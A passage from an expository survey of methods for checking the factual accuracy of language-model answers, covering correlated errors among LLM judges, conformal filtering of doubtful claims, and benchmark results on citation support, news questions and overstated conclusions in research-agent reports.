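Iyengar tested the condition using eight language models' verdicts on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by the larger factor, and the ceiling fell on 61% of problems. But the average ceiling hardly moved, and the share of right answers delivered changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA's science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers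 by a quarter and raised the share of right answers delivered by 4.8 points when the program could choose among 64 drafts.

The difference comes from shared errors. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of all the wrong answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem on a task closer to checking groundedness, which was to decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry about as much information as

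k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. The panel scored 72.0% overall and its best member 71.8%. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

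More capable judges still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By Kohli's formula, the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. A panel of eleven that included weaker open models was worth 3.8, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. Adding more independent judges therefore helps only if they are also accurate enough.

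### Applying the formula to factual answers

The derivation assumes only that every answer is either right or wrong, so the formula also applies to factual questions. The measured error rates do not carry over, because Stroebl and colleagues studied only code, and Iyengar's data come from code, mathematics and science questions. The false-accept rate of unit tests does not predict the rate for a program that compares an answer with retrieved passages.

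The rates also depend on the question and on the model that writes the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check answers to mathematics, general-knowledge and reasoning questions. The checkers recognized right answers less often on hard questions, so t tends to fall along with p. They also missed more of the errors made by stronger models. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the unit tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

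This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that accepted programs from weaker models are wrong more often, because weaker models write many more wrong programs. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every right program, Iyengar's two false-accept rates would give ceilings of 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

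A builder who switches to a better model therefore has to test the verifier again. If the verifier gives a score, adjusting its threshold may be enough. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 scoring models in Iyengar's tests accepted wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models more often than wrong answers from the weaker one. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of right answers passed, only 9 did.

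When the retrieved passage is wrong, a groundedness check tends to accept false answers and reject true ones. If the check accepts true answers to such a question with probability t = 0.2 and false ones with probability f = 0.9, a model that is right 60% of the time without the check will fall toward 25% accuracy as retries increase. The program needs better evidence to improve on that result.

Estimating the ceiling for a particular system requires labelling a sample of its drafts as right or wrong and recording whether the verifier accepts each one. The sample needs enough wrong drafts to measure f precisely. With 100 wrong drafts and a measured f of 0.3, the 95% margin of error on f is about nine percentage points, which puts the ceiling in the main example anywhere from 78% to 87%. If 60% of drafts are right, finding 100 wrong ones means labelling about 250. The result is an estimate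 for questions like those in the sample, not a guarantee for each answer.

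## Removing doubtful claims to meet a stated error rate

A builder can choose an error rate in advance by deleting the most doubtful claims from each answer, using labelled examples to decide how many to delete. Retrying until a verifier accepts doesn't allow this choice, because the error rate depends on the verifier. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) showed how to delete claims this way without changing the model in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their method, conformal factuality, adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a limit on how often a system will be wrong.

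### Setting the threshold

The builder first collects the system's answers to a set of calibration questions, which should resemble the questions users will ask.

1. **Split.** A language model breaks each answer into short claims that a person could check one at a time.
2. **Score.** The program scores each claim, with a higher score for claims more likely to be right. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many of them supported the claim.
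3. **Label.** People mark every claim in the calibration answers as right or wrong.
4. **Find a threshold for each question.** This is the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim. If the program keeps only the claims that score above it, every claim left in that answer is right.
5. **Choose one threshold for the system.** With n calibration questions and a target error rate of α, the builder sorts the n thresholds from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
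6. **Filter.** For each new answer, the program deletes every claim that doesn't score above the chosen threshold, and a language model joins the rest into readable text.

With 99 calibration questions and an error target of 10%, the builder takes the 90th smallest threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this threshold is 0.75, and an employee asks an assistant about sabbaticals. The assistant's answer contains four claims.

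| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can take a sabbatical after five years | 0.94 | Kept |
| A sabbatical lasts up to six months | 0.88 | Kept |
| Staff on sabbatical keep half their salary | 0.71 | Deleted |
| Staff must apply by March 1 | 0.42 | Deleted |

The claim about salary may well be right. The filter deletes it anyway, because it has only the score to go on.

To see why the 90th threshold is the right one, imagine that someone also labelled the new answer and found its own threshold. Together with the other 99, that makes 100 thresholds. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, its threshold is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places in the order. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, and in that case a cut-off of 0.75 removes every wrong claim from the answer. In general,

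P(every remaining claim is right) ≥ 1 − α

If no two thresholds are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter is not much stricter than it has to be. The argument requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It does not depend on the quality of the scores, so the filter would meet the target even with random scores, but it would have to delete far more claims.

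The number of calibration questions limits how strict the target can be. For a 1% error target, the builder would use the largest of the 99 thresholds. A stricter target would require a 100th threshold, which doesn't exist, so the only safe course would be to delete every claim. An error target of 0.1% needs at least 999 labelled questions.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over questions. Suppose four fifths of the questions are easy and the rest are hard, and the filtered answers contain no errors 98% of the time for easy questions and 58% of the time for hard ones. The average is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90%, so the system meets its target, but an employee who asks only hard questions gets an answer with an error 42% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the rate for any one subject or user may be far from the target.

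The guaranteed rate is also an average over the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. In practice, a builder labels one set and keeps using it. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, the long-run rate for that set will usually be between 83% and 95%. A larger set narrows this range.

The guarantee also depends on what the labellers count as right. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims by searching Google, and counted subjective statements as right. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. Automatic labelling is cheaper but can mark unsupported claims as right. In one test in *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), GPT-4o as the labeller missed about one unsupported claim in three. The filter then treats those claims as right when it sets the threshold, so the true rate of correct output may be lower than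 the reported one.

For a system that retrieves evidence, the simplest way to label a claim is to check whether the retrieved text supports it. The guarantee then covers groundedness, and getting from there to truth takes one more step. If true evidence supports an answer, the answer is true. An answer can therefore be false only if the evidence doesn't support it or the evidence itself is false, which gives

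P(answer is true) ≥ 1 − P(answer is unsupported) − P(evidence is false)

Calibration with a 10% target limits the chance of an unsupported answer to 10%. If the evidence is false for 5% of questions, at least 85% of answers are true. If it is false for 30%, at least 60% are. The real figure may be higher, because an unsupported answer can be true by luck, and some answers may be both unsupported and based on false evidence. A stricter filter lowers only the chance of an unsupported answer. It would have kept the chatbots' false claims about Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship, because the retrieved page fully supported them.

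### What remains after filtering

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. An answer counted as correct only if every claim in it was right. On short biographies, many of them of obscure people, only about a quarter of the original answers passed this test. Filtering raised the share to about 80% and deleted around half of the claims. It raised the share by roughly 15 points on both Natural Questions, where it deleted about a quarter of the claims, and mathematics problems, where it deleted about a tenth.

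In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and three award nominations but kept the claims about his newspaper, books and teaching, so the answer was still useful. For a Colombian high jumper, it removed everything, and the user received only a suggestion to try a search engine.

The method needs only the text of the model's answers, so it works through an interface that hides the model's probabilities. However, it takes 13 calls to GPT-4 to write, split and merge the answer, produce five alternatives and compare the claims with each of them. Counting repetitions also doesn't catch errors that the model makes every time. When such errors appear in the calibration answers, they raise the threshold, and the filter then deletes many correct claims.

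A filter can satisfy the guarantee by returning nothing, because an empty answer contains no wrong claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters on answers from models given a reference text, measuring how often at least one claim remained and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. At strict targets, the filters often returned empty answers or answers with too little content to be useful. Filtering also can't supply facts missing from the original answer.

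Better scores reduce the loss, and they don't require a large model. Chen and colleagues found that scoring worked better when the scorer also received the reference text. A version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights did as well as one with 32 billion at preserving enough content to answer the question. On the biographies, an even smaller entailment model, trained only to judge whether one text supports another, matched or beat the general-purpose language models.

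Chen and colleagues say the entailment model reduces computation by a factor of more than 100. Their own estimates for a single pass put the factor at about 29 compared with gpt-oss-20b, the large model in that comparison. Some of their experiments averaged five scores from the large model, which would raise the factor to nearly 150. In either case, a builder who already has the evidence has little reason to use a large model to score every claim.

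Another way to keep more content is to make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it. "Staff on sabbatical keep half their salary" could become "Staff on sabbatical keep part of their salary", which is more likely to be right and still gives the employee some information. In the method described in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), the model writes increasingly general versions of each low-confidence claim, ending with no claim at all, and a program keeps the most specific version whose confidence is high enough. According to *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), this can work better than deletion on long answers. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof covers this method because it applies to any way of weakening an answer that eventually leaves nothing.

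### When the answers no longer resemble the calibration set

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the exchangeability assumption is violated. They filtered answers by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using a threshold calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 output. The share of answers without errors fell below the target, especially at strict targets and most of all on mathematics problems. A few entailment scorers still met the target, but they deleted many correct claims to do so, and they behaved differently with other models.

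They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. They call these false claims distractors, but they are different from the irrelevant passages that other studies put in the prompt. The more errors they planted, the further the results fell below the target. Planting enough errors in the calibration answers as well restored the guarantee, but then far more answers came back empty. The test is severe because the researchers kept only false claims that a language model rated as ones it might have produced itself. Still, a builder can't know in advance how many errors of this kind a system will make.

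*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets and varied the temperature (how random the output is) and the quantization (the precision of the stored weights). Even with the same questions and the same model, these changes were enough to invalidate the calibration and make the system look more reliable than it was.

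A retrieval system therefore needs a new calibration whenever its search index or prompt changes or a round of revision is added. A filter can follow a revision loop like LLM-Augmenter's if the calibration answers went through the same loop. Keeping the calibration valid is harder for a builder who uses a model through an API, because the provider may change the model or its settings without notice. The builder can guard against this by labelling a fresh sample of answers from time to time.

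### Multi-step and agentic retrieval

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the filter to a system that searches up to three times, rewriting the query after each search. To score a claim, their program multiplies each retrieved passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and keeps the highest product. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets, using half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

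With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims, and 48.6% to 90.3% of the filtered answers were empty.

In a follow-up, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, let the model decide for itself whether to search again, and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna alongside Llama. They also separated empty answers from useful ones. If N is the share of answers that still contain something, and G is the share of those that are fully supported, then

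share that meets the guarantee = (1 − N) + N × G

A user who has received an answer cares about G, which the guarantee doesn't control. The table gives N and G for Natural Questions, the dataset on which both systems lost the most answers.

| Target | GPT-4o-mini, fixed search steps: N | G | GPT-6 Luna, choosing its own searches: N | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
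| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 51.4% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 17.2% | 89.1% |

For GPT-4o-mini, raising the target from 80% to 95% removed most of the answers and barely changed the reliability of the rest. The 71.7% may be too high, because it gives every random split the same weight. Pooling the answers from all the splits gives about 63%.

GPT-6 Luna did better. Without filtering, 65.3% of its answers were fully supported. Filtering at the 95% target raised this to 89.1% of the remaining answers, but left fewer than one question in five with an answer. On TriviaQA, the dataset the filter affected least, GPT-6 Luna answered 51.2% of questions, and 95.6% of those answers were fully supported. Across both models and all three datasets, the filter in this second study kept 10.7% to 43.2% of the claims.

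The difference between the two systems in the table probably comes more from the model than from how it searches. Rehman and Yeh tested Llama with both search methods, and its G on Natural Questions was 92.6% with fixed search steps and 91.5% when it chose its own searches.

Some of the lost claims are due to the small calibration sets. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the formula picks the 30th smallest threshold, which is the largest. A single unsupported claim with a high score can therefore set the threshold for the whole system. Using the largest threshold also raises the guarantee above the target to 30/31, or 96.8%, which is close to what Rehman and Yeh observed. With 300 questions, the formula would pick the 286th smallest threshold, so the builder could ignore the 14 questions with the highest thresholds.

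The scores are probably part of the problem too. Similarity barely distinguishes full salary from half, as in the staff-handbook example. An entailment model should separate the two better, though Chen and colleagues found that filtering with one also removed many correct claims at strict targets. The labels are another weakness, because in both studies the model that wrote the answers also judged whether the evidence supported them.

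### Guarantees that don't delete claims

Other systems use the same mathematics for a different guarantee. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that samples 15 short answers after each search, groups those that mean the same thing, and stops searching when the samples agree closely enough. Calibrating each round separately would not control the overall error rate, because the program could stop too early in any round. The method therefore divides the permitted error among the rounds.

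The program returns a set of answers. With the chosen probability, the set contains the right answer if any sample was right, and otherwise includes the option "Can't Answer". The user loses nothing to deletion but may have to choose from a long list. Average set sizes ranged from two answers for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA to 43 for Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, and a set of 43 answers to a factual question is of little use even if one is right.

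Filtering can also come before the model writes anything. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) discards retrieved passages that score below a threshold meant to keep 90% of the passages from the right source. This works only if the retriever finds the right source. On two sets of financial questions it often didn't, and the share of Llama 3's answers that a judge found consistent with the reference fell from 59.7% to 49.5% on one and from 65.3% to 49.7% on the other. On a set of specialists' questions, where retrieval worked better, filtering raised the share from 53.0% to 59.5%.

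In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) let a person decide whether to remove each claim. Their program shows one set of passages that seem to support the claim and another set that seem to contradict it. If the search found at least one passage that actually supports the claim, the first set includes such a passage with the chosen probability. The same guarantee holds for contradicting passages and the second set.

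In their example, the claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on February 10, 2020. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph give 40,625, which supports the claim, and 40,627, which contradicts it. The program puts one in each set. A filter that looked only for support would have kept the claim and hidden the disagreement. However, the guarantee failed when Jenkins and Cardei moved the program to FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, where the sets included a valid passage up to 12.7 percentage points less often than the target.

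## Tests of search-connected assistants in use

Most people who get answers based on retrieved evidence use a finished product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini with web search turned on. Its developer chooses the search engine, the instructions and any checks, and usually trains the model to work with them. Researchers testing the product from outside can measure how often users encounter errors, but they often can't tell whether the search or the model caused them. Their results also don't predict how the same model would perform when frozen and used in someone else's program.

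### Long answers with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three-question conversations. The opening questions come from a set of 950, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Two hundred of the legal questions come from a 2025 study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. After each answer, a language model playing the user asks a follow-up question. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

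For law, research and medicine, a checking program samples up to five claims from each answer and tests whether the cited source exists and supports the claim. The program fetches the full text of the source, including PDFs, because search result snippets often omit the relevant passage. A claim that fails either test counts as hallucinated. In one example, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA and adds that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The citation is correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

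For programming, the checker looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and one invented function fails the whole answer. The table shows the hallucination rates of two leading models.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
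| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average failure rate for Opus. With search, however, Opus did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. The averages combine the share of claims that failed in three subjects with the share of whole answers that failed in programming. Without programming, search lowered the failure rate from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2.

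In these rates, a true claim counts as hallucinated if its citation doesn't support it. A model without search has to cite from memory, which is hard even when it has the facts right, so the rates without search probably exaggerate how much the models got wrong. The rates with search are closer to what a careful reader would find by following the citations.

The separate results for the two tests, which Fan and colleagues give for the research questions, show what search fixed.

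| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Claim unsupported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, Opus and GPT-5.2 nearly always cited real papers. But in about three quarters of Opus's remaining hallucinations, and nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2's, the model cited a real source that doesn't support the claim. A link checker such as urlhealth wouldn't catch these errors.

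One likely cause is that the models could not open PDFs from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model might then cite a paper after seeing only its abstract. Fan and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. They think this explains much of the difference between the two. If so, some of Opus's lead may come from citing sources that are easier to read.

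Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next, because the model's input includes the whole conversation so far. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared in later ones. In programming, however, the error rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

Two postgraduate students reviewed the checker's judgments on more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The checker agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether a source existed and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time, so the checker is a little less reliable than a person, and a gap of two or three points between models on this test means very little.

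### Why short questions look nearly solved

On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of questions correctly. About 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is almost no room for improvement.

Each SimpleQA question has one short, undisputed answer, so the assistant needs to find only one page that gives it, and the citation is not graded. In HalluHard, the model selects which claims to make. These are often details that appear only in the body of a particular paper or guideline, and the model has to match each one to the right source. GPT-5 with search scored 63.8% on Seal-Hard, which falls between these extremes because its questions are short but the search results conflict.

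Obscure subjects make the problem worse. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and more likely to answer wrongly about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually learned something about an obscure work, enough to lead it to guess rather than abstain. This is a problem for any system in which the model decides when to search, because the model may not look up a title it half-recognizes.

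Google's FACTS benchmark, whose groundedness and memory scores were given earlier, also tests models with access to web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from separate tests, so the difference between them does not measure the gain from search. The models' scores are 46 points apart when answering from memory but only 11 points apart with search. A model's memory score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do in a system that retrieves evidence.

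OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the company's own tests on harder and more realistic prompts. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors in answers to three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations typical of ChatGPT, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets.

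These improvements are large but relative. OpenAI warns that it chose prompts likely to cause errors, so the underlying rates don't describe everyday use. Its description of the test mentions web access for the grader but not for the models, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from better search and how much from a better model.

### News questions: failing to find and failing to read

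Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tried to separate failures of search from failures of reading. On each of 14 days in February 2026, a program generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages. Six models answered them the same day, using their developers' own search tools. The events were too recent to be in the models' training data, although some questions concerned background that might have been included.

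| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have given it a slight advantage. The five answer options helped every model. On one day, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the models had to write their own answers.

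Three language models then sorted all 1,497 errors by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in the wrong format | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
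| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or dropped a qualification | 3.3% |

Failed or misdirected searches account for 71.5% of the errors. When an assistant found the right report, it nearly always answered correctly, and misreading the right source accounts for 49 errors out of 12,600 answers.

The percentages make the categories look more certain than they are. All three judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors. For 9.4%, each judge gave a different cause, and a fixed rule determined the category. A search failure may also be due to the model rather than the search engine. As Suzgun and colleagues point out, the model helps to write the query and choose among the results, so a better model might have found the right page with the same engine.

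Some of the errors may not be false statements. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but English-language sources give 10% to 12%, and assistants that found the English-language sources based their answers on them. Those answers could be right, but they counted as errors because they differed from the article behind the question.

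This happened most often in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The assistants write fluent Hindi, so their command of the language was probably not the problem. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap may come from the test. The BBC's Hindi service carries more local stories, which are harder to find in any language, and Suzgun and colleagues sent all their queries from US servers. The gap is a reason to test retrieval separately in every language a system will serve.

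Turning search off comes closest to showing what the model contributes on its own. On questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, the models' accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. Random guessing would score 20%, so the models already knew or could work out many of the answers. Out of 25 questions a day, Grok 4 got fewer than one wrong with search and about 12 wrong without it. GPT-5's accuracy fell the least, by 31 percentage points.

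All these questions described the news correctly, but real users often get details wrong. Suzgun and colleagues therefore altered a detail in 100 questions about North American news. One question stated that nine people missing after an avalanche had been found dead, and asked who the six survivors were. A tempting option listed six friends and three guides, which is how the article described the nine victims. The correct option was that there wasn't enough information.

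| Model | Correct on altered questions | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same four models had scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered questions from the same service. Claude often identified the problem but still chose a wrong answer, while Grok often got the right answer without mentioning that the question was wrong. The questions were built to mislead, so the scores don't show how often this happens in practice. A groundedness check could easily miss this failure, since the list of friends and guides is in the article. A verifier would have to check both the question and the answer against the evidence.

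### Research reports and their citations

In the news test, most failures happened before the assistants had the right page. Deep research agents have a different task, because they may have to combine the results of more than a hundred searches in one report.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents with instructions to cite their sources. A program paired each sentence in a report with the web page it cited and tested whether the link worked. A language model judged whether the page was about the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows seven of the models.

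| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links of the seven and one of the lowest rates of support. Its citations almost always led to a sensible page, but half of the pages don't support the text, which a reader would discover only by reading them.

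The test is strict. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, which may include sentences the citation wasn't meant to support. A sentence also fails if the judge is uncertain. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 research questions, but each model probably answered only about 30, since the shares of questions for which the models produced a usable report are all multiples of one thirtieth.

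Still, the results are close to HalluHard's for the two models that both studies tested with search. Opus 4.5 failed on 23% of citations here and 30% of items in HalluHard with search, and GPT-5.2 failed on 41% and 38% respectively. The studies used different questions, judges and settings, so together they provide better evidence than either does alone.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on the agent's searches and other tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the text fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic at every setting. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which the model mixes up facts from different pages. Another possible explanation is that an agent with more material makes more specific claims, which are harder to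 support.

This is consistent with the benefit of search in HalluHard, which compared some searching with none. But it means a builder can't assume that a report based on 150 searches is more reliable than one based on ten.

### Where in the system the error enters

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used the internal logs of three open-source systems to determine whether an agent misread a page, lost track of it later or attached the wrong citation at the end, which an outside test can't show. Each system divides the work among several language models. A searcher collects and condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

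The method compares what each part wrote with what that part had received. A sentence can go wrong in four ways:

- **Hallucination:** nothing in the input fully supports it.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the support comes from text that had no citation.
- **Missing citation:** the input had a citation, but the sentence has none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence leaves out a source that it needs.

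For each faulty sentence in the final report, the program starts with the orchestrator and works backward until it finds a part that introduced an error. The table shows the results for AI-Q, a system from Nvidia.

| Part of AI-Q | Its own sentences with a mistake | Final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
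| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator causes most of the errors in the report, even though it makes far fewer mistakes than the researcher. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is that the program traces errors back from the report and stops at the first one it finds. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the program counts only the orchestrator's error. The 84.7% is therefore best read as the share of errors that a perfect researcher would not have prevented.

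About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were faults in the citations. In a second system, MS-Agent, nearly all the orchestrator's errors were citation faults, and some of its citations pointed to the system's own notes instead of a web page. The third system, TrajectoryKit, ran a small open model in every role. Hallucinations made up 95% of its errors, and these were often precise statistics attributed to sources that don't contain them. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model explains the difference, since the three systems have similar designs, but they didn't test this by swapping the models.

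The most reliable material in AI-Q was text copied word for word from a single page, which was misleading or unclear only 3.8% of the time. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator these snippets instead of the researcher's notes. They also added an instruction not to use information without a citation, and neither fix changes a model's weights.

| Version of AI-Q | Sentences supported by their citations | Citation precision |
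|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

With only 50 questions, each figure for supported sentences has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain of five points is promising but not certain. The snippets also raised citation precision by 6.5 points, about twice as much as the instruction did. Citation precision is lower when a report includes citations that don't help to support its sentences. The overall quality score of the reports hardly changed.

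The labels come from a language model too. They matched the human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences, which is good enough to find the weak part of a system but not to settle individual cases.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A report can cite a supporting source for every sentence and still mislead. Suppose an agent cites three pages reporting that a drug works in adults and two reporting that it doesn't work in older patients. The sentence "The drug is effective" would pass a check against its sources because three pages support it, even though it omits the results for older patients.

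Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. To measure it, they extract a report's main conclusions and search all the pages it cites, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A language-model judge sees both sets of evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 (a fair reflection of the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence.

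They tested seven systems, including several recent ones. The table covers ResearcherBench, the largest of their four sets of questions.

| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
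| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These percentages depend on a judgment that people also disagree on. Two annotators scored 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score 58% of the time. The judge gave the same score as one of them 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time. But when the judge gave a conclusion 3 or more, that annotator agreed only 62% of the time. The large differences between systems are more reliable than the exact percentages.

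Agents were especially prone to overstatement when asked which of two approaches is better, probably because such questions push them to choose one. They also combined separate findings into a claim nobody had tested, or left out the conditions under which a result held.

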